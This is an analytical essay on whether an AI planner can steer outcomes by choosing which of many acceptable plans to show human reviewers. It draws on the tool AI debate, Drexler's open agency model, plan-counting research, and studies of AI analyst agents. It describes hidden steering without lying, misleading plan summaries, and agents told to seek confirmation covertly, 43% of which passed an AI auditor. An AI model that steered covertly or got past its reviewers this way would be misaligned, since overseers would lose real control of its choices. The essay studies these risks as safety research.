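# How many plans pass human review in open-world tasks, and how far their results diverge

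## Planners, reviewers and the set of approved plans

One long-standing proposal in AI safety is to have very capable AI systems write plans that go ahead only if people approve them. Human organisations already work this way when managers bring a strategy to a board, or engineers bring a design to a client, and the board or client can refuse.

For a task like running a company, a board would probably accept many different plans, but it will see only a handful. Whoever picks that handful may have a large influence on what happens later, even if the board can refuse any plan and is never overruled. That influence depends on how many plans would pass, how different their results are, whether the differences last, whether anyone can foresee them, and how much of the choice a careful review can return to the board. Nobody has measured these things for AI systems that plan better than people do,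 so the evidence has to come from arithmetic, from fields where researchers have sampled sets of acceptable plans, and from economics, political science and philosophy.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) contrasts two ways of putting advanced AI to work. In the unitary-agent model, a single system both forms plans internally and carries them out, so people face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent whose plans they may be unable to read. In the open agency model, different systems hold different roles. People give a goal, with budgets and other constraints, to several generative models, and the models write diverse plans, most of which nobody will use. Separate AI critics compare and evaluate the plans and help people choose one. Task-oriented agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors report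 on results so that people can revise the plan. This division of roles is meant to provide the safety, and Drexler stresses that a model of any capability could fill any role.

He restated the idea in January 2026, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, with more emphasis on competition. In this version, several planning systems compete to develop better options and sharper criticisms of each other's work, and the plans include provisions for their own revision.

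Drexler's examples of tasks that fit the arrangement are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug, all of which require coordinating many skills and technologies over time. He is content to leave narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as playing a board game or driving a car, to a single agent.

The related distinction between closed and open-world tasks matters more for counting plans. A closed task, such as solving a Rubik's Cube, has fixed rules and a goal that someone can check. In an open-world task, nobody can list all the relevant actions and effects in advance. There may be many ways to solve a cube, but they all produce the same result. Two drug programmes that both satisfy a review committee, however, may produce different drugs for different patients at different prices.

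In an invented example, a new company wants to make batteries that store electricity in people's homes, and its board asks an AI system for a ten-year plan. The plan has to settle about 40 decisions. Some concern price and ownership, such as whether households buy the battery, lease it or host one that belongs to a utility. Others concern repair (a sealed pack or modules that any electrician can replace), data standards (whether other firms' software may connect to the battery) and the sites of factories and depots. The board wants a plan that is legal, meets fire-safety rules, stays within the capital the company can raise and makes money by the seventh year.

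### What the approved set contains

Call the system or person that writes and proposes plans the planner. The reviewer is the person or panel that accepts or rejects them, together with any AI critics they rely on. The acceptance bar is the standard that a plan has to meet. For a given task, the approved set is

A(r, b) = { p : reviewer r accepts plan p under bar b }.

The set of approved plans includes plans nobody has thought of, if the reviewer would accept them. There is therefore no reason to expect it to match the set of plans a planner can find with its available time and computing power, and it is probably much larger. The planner submits only some of the plans it finds, and the plan that goes ahead must be one of those that the reviewer accepts.

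In the 2012 debate over AI advisers, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* used route planning to explain the gap between the plans that could pass and those a planner can find. A route planner doesn't check every road. Weighted A* search, a standard fast method, guarantees a route within a known factor of the optimal one, but which route it returns depends on the details of the algorithm. For general problems, he expects the same effect on a bigger scale, with a good answer shaped partly by the goal and partly by what is "easy to invent" for the system. So a planner can favour one region of the approved set because its search gets there first, without anyone having intended it.

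The cut from plans found to plans submitted can be just as severe. In design notes by a forum writer who signs as Eli, a simulator generates "hundreds? millions?" of plans that reach the user's goal, a model of the user's preferences ranks them, and the user explores the few at the top. The user has a real choice among those few, but the ranking model has already done almost all of the selection.

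The size of the approved set depends on the reviewer's standard for approval. *The Satisficing Trap*, in You On AI Encyclopedia, recounts that Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for taking the first option that meets one's minimum criteria instead of searching for the best. For a satisficing reviewer, the approved set contains every plan that meets the minimum, and the order in which plans arrive determines which one is chosen. If the home-battery board takes the first plan that makes money by year seven, the planner's ordering determines which of those plans the board adopts.

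A board that insists on the best plan can narrow the set to one plan or a few ties only if it can rank all the plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on AI as a collection of services, Drexler (2019) points out that people's preferences may not reduce to any known or consistent scale of value. He suggests that AI advisers instead offer options by the Pareto criterion, which keeps a plan if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Many plans can pass this test, including both a cheap sealed battery and a more expensive repairable one. The board can't choose the best of them until someone decides how much money repairability is worth, and if the planner decides that, it has made a good part of the choice.

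The set also depends on what the reviewer reads. Reviewers of a ten-year plan see only a description of it, d(p), so the definition should be that p is in the set if r accepts d(p) under b. Two plans with the same description therefore pass or fail together. If the board's summary contains the line "build a regional service network", the board approves or rejects every version of that network together, and whoever fills in the details later picks the version. A more detailed description lets the reviewer accept some versions and reject others, but it takes longer to review.

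Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, also part of the 2012 debate, thought this dependence nearly fatal. He argued that the most efficient plan for a grand goal will read like a long list of instructions (run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, write to this politician) rather than a sentence in English, and people will have to judge it by a summary that the AI system wrote. He worried that the summary could make a catastrophic plan sound pleasant. Reviewers depend on the summary even when no plan is catastrophic and the summary is honest, because an honest summary still leaves things out. Drexler's answer is that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That gives planners a reason to explain their plans, but the board still has limited time to read them.

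Reviewers also disagree. If the home-battery board must be unanimous, its approved set contains only the plans every member would accept, and may be small or empty. If one member's approval is enough, the set contains every plan that at least one member would accept. A majority rule gives a set between these two. A tired panel might also accept a plan it refused a few days earlier, in which case it makes more sense to give each plan a probability of passing than to define a fixed approved set.

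### Three awkward cases

Suppose two plans for the battery company are identical except that one names supplier X for the cable fittings and the other names supplier Y. By the definition, these are two members of the approved set, but the difference is normally trivial, and counting every such variant would give an absurdly large number. It is more useful to count outcome classes, meaning groups of results that are treated as the same for the purpose at hand. Armstrong's essay imagines asking a superintelligent system to prevent human suffering and getting back a list on which it kills everyone by plague, nuclear weapons, nanobots and many other means before anything nice appears, if it ever does. The list is long but offers almost no choice. But a supplier's name can matter. If X is the only maker of a particular cell format, naming X may fix the price of spare parts for a decade. Plans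 therefore have to be compared by their results, because the length of the difference on paper is a poor guide to them.

A board might well approve a plan that reads, in full, "hire a capable manager, who will decide", and boards often approve something close to it. This is one plan, but its results range over everything the manager might do. If the planner also recommends the manager and knows that person's leanings, it can settle questions the board never discussed. Otherwise the planner has no influence over those questions, and the manager becomes a planner whose later proposals need their own review. Armstrong noticed an extreme form of this. A powerful AI system is itself one of the available resources, so many of the highest-scoring plans may amount to building another AI system with certain motivations and leaving the rest to it.

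Finally, most serious plans have branches. A plan might call for switching to sodium cells if lithium doubles in price, or for going back to the board if a utility offers to buy the whole fleet. Such a plan maps events to actions, and two plans that differ only in branches that never come up will have the same results. That makes the approved set look bigger than it is. Branches also make review harder, because the board approves all of them while probably reading only the likely ones. Drexler's example of a conditional strategy is American nuclear policy, which planners have revised over decades. Its most consequential branch, which everybody hopes never to use, provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice.

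### The argument for a large residual influence

The argument that picking among approved plans confers a lot of power rests on five premises.

1. For an open-world task, many plans pass review, even after one merges plans that differ only trivially.
2. The results of these plans differ in ways that people care about.
3. The differences last, because later decisions don't undo them.
4. The planner can foresee the differences well enough to choose between them.
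5. Review cannot remove the differences, even when the reviewers are careful and have help.

If all five hold, a planner could steer, meaning make a particular class of outcomes more likely, without lying to its reviewers or proposing anything they would reject. In the battery example, it might prefer a world in which one firm's software controls the electricity stored in millions of homes. It would then submit good plans built on leases, sealed packs and a closed data standard, and not write equally good plans built on sales, repair and open standards.

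Nobody seems to have set out all five premises together, and the argument combines parts that different people developed for other purposes. The oldest parts come from the debate on "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In the definitions that Armstrong quotes, both kinds of system calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The agent then performs the action, whereas the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky's definition leaves open who chooses which actions the tool reports when there are far more good ones than a person can read.

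Armstrong's reply gives an argument for persistence. A system that ranks plans by how well they achieve the goal will give a lower rank to any plan that people would abandon halfway. The top-ranked plans will therefore be ones that people won't want to stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late. This seems right for a system that scores plans this way, though people may also never want to stop a plan simply because it is good.

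Yudkowsky gives two examples of why review is difficult. When a chess computer recommends a move and the player asks why, the true answer is a search tree with billions of positions. When an AI system claims that a DNA sequence codes for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein folds as claimed. He also concedes that he made little progress in trying to describe exactly what one gains when a person "approves a suggestion" from an AI. The set of approved plans allows at least a partial answer. Approval rules out every plan outside the set, which may be a great many and may include every disaster the reviewer can recognise, but it does not affect which plan is chosen from inside the set.

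The foresight premise has the least support in these texts. Armstrong assumes a superintelligent planner, and Yudkowsky lists the system's world model among the parts that nobody had yet explained. It is also the easiest premise to drop, though the argument is weaker without it. If plans pass review, differ and have lasting effects, the choice between them matters even when no one can foresee the results, but it matters in the way a coin toss would. In a middle case, one planner advising thousands of companies might tend to suggest leases before sales without foreseeing the results, and the effects of that tendency would add up across the companies.

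### The opposing view

Drexler's position is the strongest statement of the other side, and it bears on nearly every premise.

He would have competing systems write the proposals, so if one planner left out all the repairable batteries, its rivals would have good reason to propose them. Adversarial critics would look for anything a proposal plays down. To collude, all these systems would have to cooperate towards a shared improper goal, and he thinks diverse training, opposed roles and limited communication make such cooperation fragile.

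He also has a precise answer to the fear of manipulation. Suppose an adviser's score depends on the results it brings about. Leaving aside what happens if the client refuses, its score for a piece of advice is roughly

P(client accepts) × E(value of results, given acceptance),

and the adviser can raise it by becoming more persuasive. Drexler's 2019 report proposes to score the second factor alone. The probability of acceptance drops out, and with it any reason to oversell. This is a neat result, and it removes one route by which a planner might corrupt a review. It has less to offer on the choice between plans that are about equally good. If a thousand plans for the battery company have the same expected value to the client, the rule gives the adviser no reason to prefer any of them, and some other feature of the system will break the tie. Nor does it reach Armstrong's worry about plans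 that people never stop, unless the designers also condition on every later decision to carry on. Drexler himself warns that competition for users may favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

He is more confident about persistence. Strategies are normally open to revision, so "adopting a long-term strategy need not entail long-term commitments". A board that chose leases in year one can offer sales in year four. Quality matters more than speed in strategy, so people will have time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions could just as well offer people an excellent set of options. For these reasons, he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

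A bounded task may also keep a planner from seeking power, but it need not limit how far ahead the plan extends. According to a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a service that optimises for a bounded task will not run a long-term planning process, and so will not adopt the usual dangerous subgoals, such as gathering power. That may well be true of the service, but writing a ten-year plan can be a bounded task. Even a planner with no ambitions would still have to choose which plan to write.

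One reader, commenting on Drexler's 2023 post, goes further than he does and argues that planners would not produce many different plans. The reader reasons that rational agents cannot agree to disagree, so ten or twenty separately queried models should return almost the same plan, and a model that returns a different one reveals itself as deceptive. But that principle applies to beliefs, and two planners who agree on every forecast can still choose differently between equally good options. The check would also flag honest minority proposals as deceitful, which would work against the diversity Drexler wants from his planners.

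Richard Ngo (2019), who had discussed Drexler's picture with him at length, challenges it most directly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Ngo doubts that complex work splits into separate services with interfaces that people can understand, or at least that such services could compete with systems that learn their own internal organisation. He also doubts that people would stay involved. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategic advice one AI system gives, or on the way another carries it out, a firm under competitive pressure has no reason to keep the executive. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that the resulting consolidated system, with a goal like maximising shareholder value, would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

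They disagree about what the human reviewer contributes. A board that can't improve a single plan still has a reason to choose among them if they differ in ways that only the board can weigh, such as how much control households should have over their own electricity. But the board has to be able to see that difference in what it reads, and someone has to give it plans of both kinds.

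## How many plans pass

Suppose that each of the 40 decisions in the battery company's ten-year plan has three sensible options, and that any option for one decision can go with any option for the others. The number of possible plans is then

3^40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19.

If the board also accepts only one plan in a million, about 1.2 × 10^13 plans still pass. At one plan a minute, a board member would need 23 million years to read them all.

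These numbers are easier to handle in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so n bits identify one of 2^n such options. Choosing one of the 3^40 plans takes 40 × log2(3) = 63.4 bits. The board passes one plan in a million, which removes log2(10^6) = 19.9 bits and leaves 43.5 for whoever picks among the plans that pass.

Nobody has measured the pass rate. One in a million is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it very much. Making the board ten times stricter removes 3.3 more bits. Rejecting all but one plan in a million shrinks the set about as much as settling 12 or 13 of the 40 decisions. The count depends much more on how many decisions still have at least two acceptable options. If the board strikes out one option in every decision, 2^40 plans remain, about a trillion, but only one remains if it strikes out two.

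### Dependent decisions and stricter bars

The assumption that the decisions are independent is too generous. A company that leases its batteries stays responsible for repairing them, so it will want depots near its customers and a lot of capital early on. Once the board has settled the question of ownership, several other decisions are nearly settled too. In general, the bits in a whole plan are the sum of the bits left in each decision after the earlier ones are fixed:

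H(D1, …, D40) = H(D1) + H(D2 | D1) + … + H(D40 | D1, …, D39).

If each decision, given the earlier ones, offers the equivalent of 1.5 equally likely options instead of three, the total drops to 1.5^40, or about 11 million plans. At the same pass rate of one in a million, about 11 plans pass, down from twelve trillion. Because halving the number of options changes the result this much, the arithmetic alone can't show that many plans pass. The estimate could also be too low, because 40 decisions is a very coarse description of ten years of a company's life. With 400 decisions and the same 1.5 options each, about 10^64 plans would pass.

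A bar can also rule out whole families of plans at once. If the banks will finance the company only when households buy their batteries, every plan built on leasing or utility ownership fails, which is two-thirds of the original total. Thirteen requirements of this kind, each allowing only one option out of three, would bring the pass rate to about one in 1.6 million, and the surviving plans would all share the same 13 answers. If a bar with a similar pass rate scattered its rejections across the whole space instead, it would leave far more of the important decisions open. The 20 most important decisions have about 3.5 billion possible combinations of answers, and each combination would still have around 3,500 approved plans.

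### From plans to results

Most of the twelve trillion plans differ in minor details, such as which depot opens first. Suppose the board cares only whether households own their batteries, whether an ordinary electrician can repair them, and whether other firms' software can connect to them. That gives eight outcome classes, so the choice of plan can carry at most log2(8) = 3 bits of information about which class results, and less if chance events also affect the result. The other 40.5 bits only distinguish between plans whose results the board would treat as the same.

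A planner trying to steer the outcome would therefore need only one approved plan in the class it preferred, and the trillions of others would add nothing to its influence. But bits measure only how finely someone can choose, so even three bits can matter a great deal if one of the eight classes is a world in which a single firm controls the electricity stored in millions of homes.

The number of classes also depends on who defines them. A grid operator might care whether the batteries can supply power during a blackout, and this distinction would double the eight classes to sixteen. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, studied the case where the user's preferences are unknown. If they were known, all plans could be sorted into classes so that the user prefers some classes to others but has no preference among plans in the same class. Their planner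 instead measures how far apart two plans are by their actions, the states they pass through or the causal links between their steps, and offers a small set of plans that are far apart. They assume that plans which differ more on these measures are less likely to be equally good to the user. This is a sensible default, but it will sometimes fail, because changing a single supplier can matter a great deal and reordering half the steps may not affect the result.

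A planner may also propose some classes far more often than others. Let p_i be the share of its proposals that fall into class i. The effective number of plans is

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p_i log2(p_i).

If a planner proposes all eight classes equally often, N is 8. If it proposes one class 80% of the time and divides the remaining 20% equally among the other seven, N is about 2.4. N measures how varied the planner's usual proposals are. The approved set may be much more varied, and the planner could still propose one of the rare classes if it had a reason to.

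### Exact counts in closed tasks

Researchers in AI planning can count the plans for closed tasks exactly. Such a task consists of facts that can be true or false, actions with preconditions and effects, a starting state and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The researchers have to limit the length of plans, because otherwise a plan could pick up a block and put it down again any number of times.

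*Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) turns such a task into a formula of propositional logic, with a variable for each fact and each action at every step. The formula's clauses fix the starting state and the goal, allow at most one action per step, and give each action its proper effects. Any unused steps go to the end, so that each plan corresponds to exactly one way of making the formula true. The paper's tool, Planalyst, then does the hard part, which is compiling the formula into a form that makes counting the solutions quick.

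Planalyst had half an hour for each of 1,094 tasks from planning competitions. With plans limited to the best known length, it counted the plans for 335 tasks. Among the tasks that the tested programs could count, the median was above 100 plans and the maximum above 10^15. With plans allowed to be up to 50% longer, Planalyst counted them for 170 tasks, and the median rose above a million and the maximum above 10^21. The programs presumably ran out of time more often on tasks with more plans, so the typical numbers across all the tasks are probably higher.

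Nobody can look through 10^21 plans, so the same researchers also study facets. A facet is an action that occurs in some plans but not all. In their toy example, a researcher has to wake up, travel to a conference and give a talk, and may or may not get ready first. Getting ready is the only facet, because every plan contains the other three actions. Deciding whether an action is a facet is NP-complete, which is hard in the worst case but, on standard assumptions, much easier than counting all the plans.

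In *PlanPilot*, Gnad, Corrêa and colleagues built a tool that lets a user explore a set of plans by requiring or forbidding facets. In their demonstration, four blocks must be stacked in one tower, with block A at the bottom and D at the top. The shortest plan takes six actions, but there are 18,697 plans with at most twelve actions, and these have 360 facets. Requiring the plan to start by picking up A leaves 1,469 plans, and also requiring it to put down C at step seven leaves 25. One of these picks up A and puts it straight back on the table, and later does the same with C before picking C up again to build the tower.

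All 18,697 plans end with the same tower. The choice among them carries 14.2 bits of information about the sequence of moves but none about the result, unless someone cares about the moves themselves. This is the clearest case of having many plans to choose from but giving the planner almost no influence.

Airbus moves aircraft parts between its factories in large cargo planes, and its engineers have to unload the parts, store them on racks and deliver them to the production lines. In *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces*, Gnad, Hecher and colleagues found a shortest plan for 31 of 48 solvable versions of this problem. One planner failed to list all the shortest plans for any version, and another succeeded for only two, because a version can have millions or even billions of them. There were far fewer facets than plans, so a user could see which choices remained open in more of the versions.

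Here the differences between plans of equal length matter to the engineers. For example, they would like to keep one rack empty in case the flight schedule changes, and to put small frames on small racks. Gnad and his co-authors report that it isn't feasible to represent such constraints fully in the planning model, so people have to question a finished plan and revise it. Even in this closed and well-studied task, the formal goal doesn't include everything that would lead an engineer to accept or reject a plan.

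In *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, Horn and Gnad (2026) later added a language model that translates plain English into PlanPilot's commands. Ten people who were new to planning each tried 12 tasks with blocks. With the language model, they solved all 12 in about a third of the time they took without it, when they solved 9.5 on average. But the language model misreported a number from PlanPilot's output in one case, and it sometimes picked the wrong facet when a user asked for the one that left the most plans open.

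None of these methods can count the plans for a battery company. They need a complete list of actions, the exact effects of each action and a goal that a program can check, and an open-world task has none of these. A board judges the plans instead, and nobody knows how it would rule on most of them. When exact counting is infeasible, researchers can sometimes sample acceptable solutions, as they do for electoral maps. The idea of a facet still applies, though. A planner could list for the board which of the 40 decisions differ among the good plans it has found, and a list of at most 40 decisions is short enough to read.

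### A random plan that succeeds

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Rob Bensinger argues that carrying out a random plan would very probably kill everyone, if all we knew about the plan was that it would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as building a fast-running emulation of a whole human brain. He imagines drawing the plan from everything one could write in an existing formal language, with weights that depend on length. Readers took him to mean that shorter plans get more weight.

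One reason he gives is that a goal this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would be enough to do many other dangerous things. Another is that, for almost any goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats along the way. Human bodies, and the food, air and water they depend on, are resources, and people are a potential threat because they might build a rival system. He makes this claim about the vast majority of successful plans, not all of them.

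The claim is about P(disaster | the plan succeeds), but the risk from a reviewed planner is P(disaster | the reviewer accepts the plan). These probabilities can differ greatly because a reviewer will accept some plans that would fail and reject some that would succeed. If the reviewer can recognise lethal plans, none will be approved, however common they are among successful plans, and trillions of other plans may still pass.

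The claim does matter when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are a million lethal plans for every safe one, and that the reviewer approves every safe plan and one in a thousand lethal plans. The reviewer catches 99.9% of lethal plans, but the approved set still contains a thousand lethal plans for each safe one, so a plan drawn from it at random would almost certainly be lethal. How accurate a reviewer has to be therefore depends on what share of the plans they review are lethal.

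That mix depends on the planner, which doesn't draw from all possible plans at random. Bensinger expects machine learning to produce systems closer to random sampling than to a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he grants that neither is a good approximation. He also thinks people are optimistic about ordinary plans because those plans are weak or because humans wrote them. His claim doesn't cover a plan to sell home batteries, which is weak in this sense, but it might cover a plan to develop and deploy a radically new technology.

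Critics of the essay focused on the weighting. They pointed out that any method of producing plans can be described as random sampling under some set of weights, so the conclusion needs a specific account of the weights and how they differ from those behind human plans. One critic couldn't see why lethal plans should dominate if plans only have to succeed. This is a strong objection, because steps that seize resources and remove rivals make a plan longer. If each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight, 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. But some short plans are dangerous too. The shortest successful plan may be to build another powerful AI system and leave the work to it, which is the case that worried Armstrong.

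Another critic distinguished a preference for short plans from a preference for simple models of the world that then generate plans. Training a neural network may favour simple models, and the plans they generate need not be short or strange. Others argued that a network trained on human writing will tend to propose what people would propose. One reader who shared Bensinger's worry suggested restating the argument without the random draw. The restated argument is that human plans come from a distribution shaped by biology and culture, and that an artificial network's distribution will differ from a person's much more than two people's differ from each other. This version is easier to defend, and researchers can partly test it by looking at what language models propose.

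### How varied the proposals are

The tests so far suggest that language models propose a rather narrow range of ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. To remove near-duplicates, the researchers turned each idea into a vector that represents its meaning and discarded ideas whose similarity to another was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. About 5% remained, or roughly 200 ideas per topic. If these are the distinct classes, the choice among 4,000 ideas carries at most 7.6 bits, compared with 12 if all the ideas had been different. The figure depends on the threshold, which the researchers set after looking at examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model.

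Despite the repetition, expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the model's best ideas as more novel than those written by human experts. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them at random. Scores for the model's ideas then fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. So the number of proposals that pass on paper can be a poor guide to how many would still pass once reviewers saw the results.

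Different models also give similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 responses per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not give real diversity. This matters for Drexler's proposal, which relies on competing planners to supply the options that any one of them leaves out.

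A re-examination a year later weakens this finding. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) note that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that express clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The lower end of the range that Jiang's team reported between models is therefore about what one would expect from different ideas. Still, pairs of answers in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so the original answers were somewhat more alike than answers with different ideas.

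Schaeffer's team also counted ideas directly, using the effective number. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when they counted every comparison, but some responses gave several. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, it was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They had no reliable human answers for comparison, and human writers might be almost as repetitive, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

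A short metaphor involves one main choice and the battery plan involves 40, so that figure can't be applied directly to a ten-year plan. If a planner's choices had an effective number of 1.86 for each decision and were independent, it would propose the equivalent of 1.86^40, or about 60 billion, different plans. If the choices were strongly correlated, so that a planner that chose leases nearly always chose sealed packs and closed software too, the number might be as low as two or three. No study seems to have measured this for business plans, but Si's result suggests that whole proposals can also repeat heavily.

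The board might accept thousands of plans that the planner never thinks of, so many plans could pass even if the planner proposes only a narrow range. Judging by the metaphor results, asking for something less obvious widens the range only a little. When Schaeffer's team told the models to write like a startling poet or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses the team could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change small enough to be chance.

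## Two sampled sets: data analyses and electoral maps

Measuring how far the results of approved plans diverge requires producing many such plans and working out the result of each. Researchers have done this for two kinds of task, analysing a fixed dataset and dividing a state into electoral districts. In a data analysis, the plan is the full method, the reviewer is whoever judges whether the method is sound, and the result is an answer to a research question. In districting, the plan is a map, which passes if it meets criteria such as equal population, and the result is the number of seats each party wins.

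### Human analysts

Anyone who analyses a dataset must decide which records to leave out, how to measure each concept, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. As Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

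Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues randomly sampled 20 of these teams. With each team weighted equally, 22% of the teams' statistical models showed a statistically significant fall in support, 19% showed a significant rise, and 59% showed no significant effect.

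Researchers may have picked these questions because they expected disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) guarded against this by using a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts reanalysed the original data for one claim from each study. In total, 457 people produced 504 new analyses.

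The paper reports two different findings of 34%, one about effect sizes and one about conclusions. The researchers converted the results to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and found that 34% of 396 new estimates were within 0.05 of the original. Separately, for 34 of the 100 claims, every new analyst reported finding evidence for the original claim. The matching numbers are a coincidence, and both depend on how strict the definition is. The share of matching estimates rises to 57% if they may differ by 0.20, and 80 of the 100 claims pass if only more than half of the analysts have to report evidence for them.

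About 74% of the individual new analyses reached the same conclusion as the original, a higher rate than "one third" suggests. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Across the whole sample, that is an effective number of about 1.9 conclusions out of a possible three. When analysts disagreed, it was usually about whether the evidence was strong enough to show an effect, and rarely about the direction of the effect.

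Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no closer to the original results, and peer evaluators found no sign that poor methods were responsible. The type of study seemed to matter. Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every new analysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data, perhaps because experiments leave the analyst fewer choices. The true range of results could be wider than the study found, since each claim had only about five analysts and all of them could read the original paper.

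### AI analysts and an AI auditor

Studies with human teams take months or years to organise. Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents that could write and run code. They used three datasets:

- the data on football referees;
- a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to complete tasks;
- American election surveys, with the question of whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely.

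All agents analyzing a given dataset had to estimate the same precisely defined quantity, so they couldn't disagree merely because they were measuring different things. Each agent chose everything else, including how to clean the data and which model to fit.

The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Each agent had one of five personas. The first was neutral, the second expected the hypothesis to be false, and the third expected it to be true. The fourth was told to search widely for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis. The fifth was told to do the same, but by whatever means necessary and without mentioning this goal in its report.

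A separate AI auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It scored the analysis on 13 points, such as whether the conclusion followed from the estimate, and passed or rejected the run. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of the runs by the neutral, sceptical and optimistic personas. It rejected 53% of the runs by agents told to seek confirmation, and 57% of the runs by agents told to seek it by any means.

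The agents reached very different conclusions from the same data. In the election surveys, the estimates ranged from negative to positive even among the runs that passed. In all three datasets, runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the sceptical one. The gap was 34 percentage points in the election surveys and as much as 66 in the programming trial. It is unclear from the paper's text whether these gaps were calculated before or after the audit, so they can't be taken as the spread among approved analyses.

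Bertran and colleagues are also vague about how much the audit helped. They report that filtering made little difference to the first three personas but noticeably reduced support among the two that sought confirmation, especially in the programming trial. The spread between personas narrowed but didn't disappear, and they give no overall figure for the change.

Expecting a particular answer had only a modest effect, so most of the shift came from agents that were told to search for one. The auditor caught many of them, but 43% of the runs with the most extreme instructions passed, even though the auditor could see every step. Some of these runs may have been sound analyses, since an agent may not try to distort the result, or may try and fail. Human reviewers usually see much less than this auditor did.

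Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents a more detailed plan, the documented method of one human team from the football study, and let the agents depart from it where they thought a change was warranted. The resulting estimates clustered around the human team's own, and the choices the team had left undocumented didn't change the conclusion. This was one method on one dataset, and another could leave more important choices open.

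Alizadeh and colleagues ran a similar test with more steps, asking two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 published coefficients from the study behind the immigration question. Given only the methods section, Claude Code matched the direction and significance of 69% of the coefficients, and Codex matched 78%. When the agents also had the exact regression model, these figures rose to 93% and 98%. But they reliably matched the published digits only when they had the original code. The written account left out details such as how to code a missing income, and each agent filled these gaps in its own reasonable way. A description can therefore be detailed enough to settle the conclusion but still allow many versions of the method.

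### Opposite conclusions that pass review

The personas that changed results most in Bertran's study had more or less been told to cheat. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found large differences without any such instruction. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: the effects of immigration on public support for welfare programmes, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs, each described in a short paragraph, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously.

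The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. With 20 agents for each persona, the experiment produced 160 final analyses.

Agents with pro-immigration personas tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration personas tended to find that it reduces support. The average gap between them was 0.020, or two percentage points of welfare support for each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72% of the human gap. The other three questions showed the same pattern. When Miao and colleagues removed any real relationship by shuffling the immigration figures between countries and years, a gap of 0.008 remained, which must have come from the agents' choices alone.

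An AI reviewer based on a different model, GPT-5.4, approved 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the gaps above are among those 137. Three people with PhD-level statistical training also judged each analysis in a sample of 40, without knowing that an AI agent had written it. At least two of the three approved 31 of the 40 (78%). Opposing personas had similar pass rates, so enforcing the same standard more strictly would probably not have removed one side's analyses.

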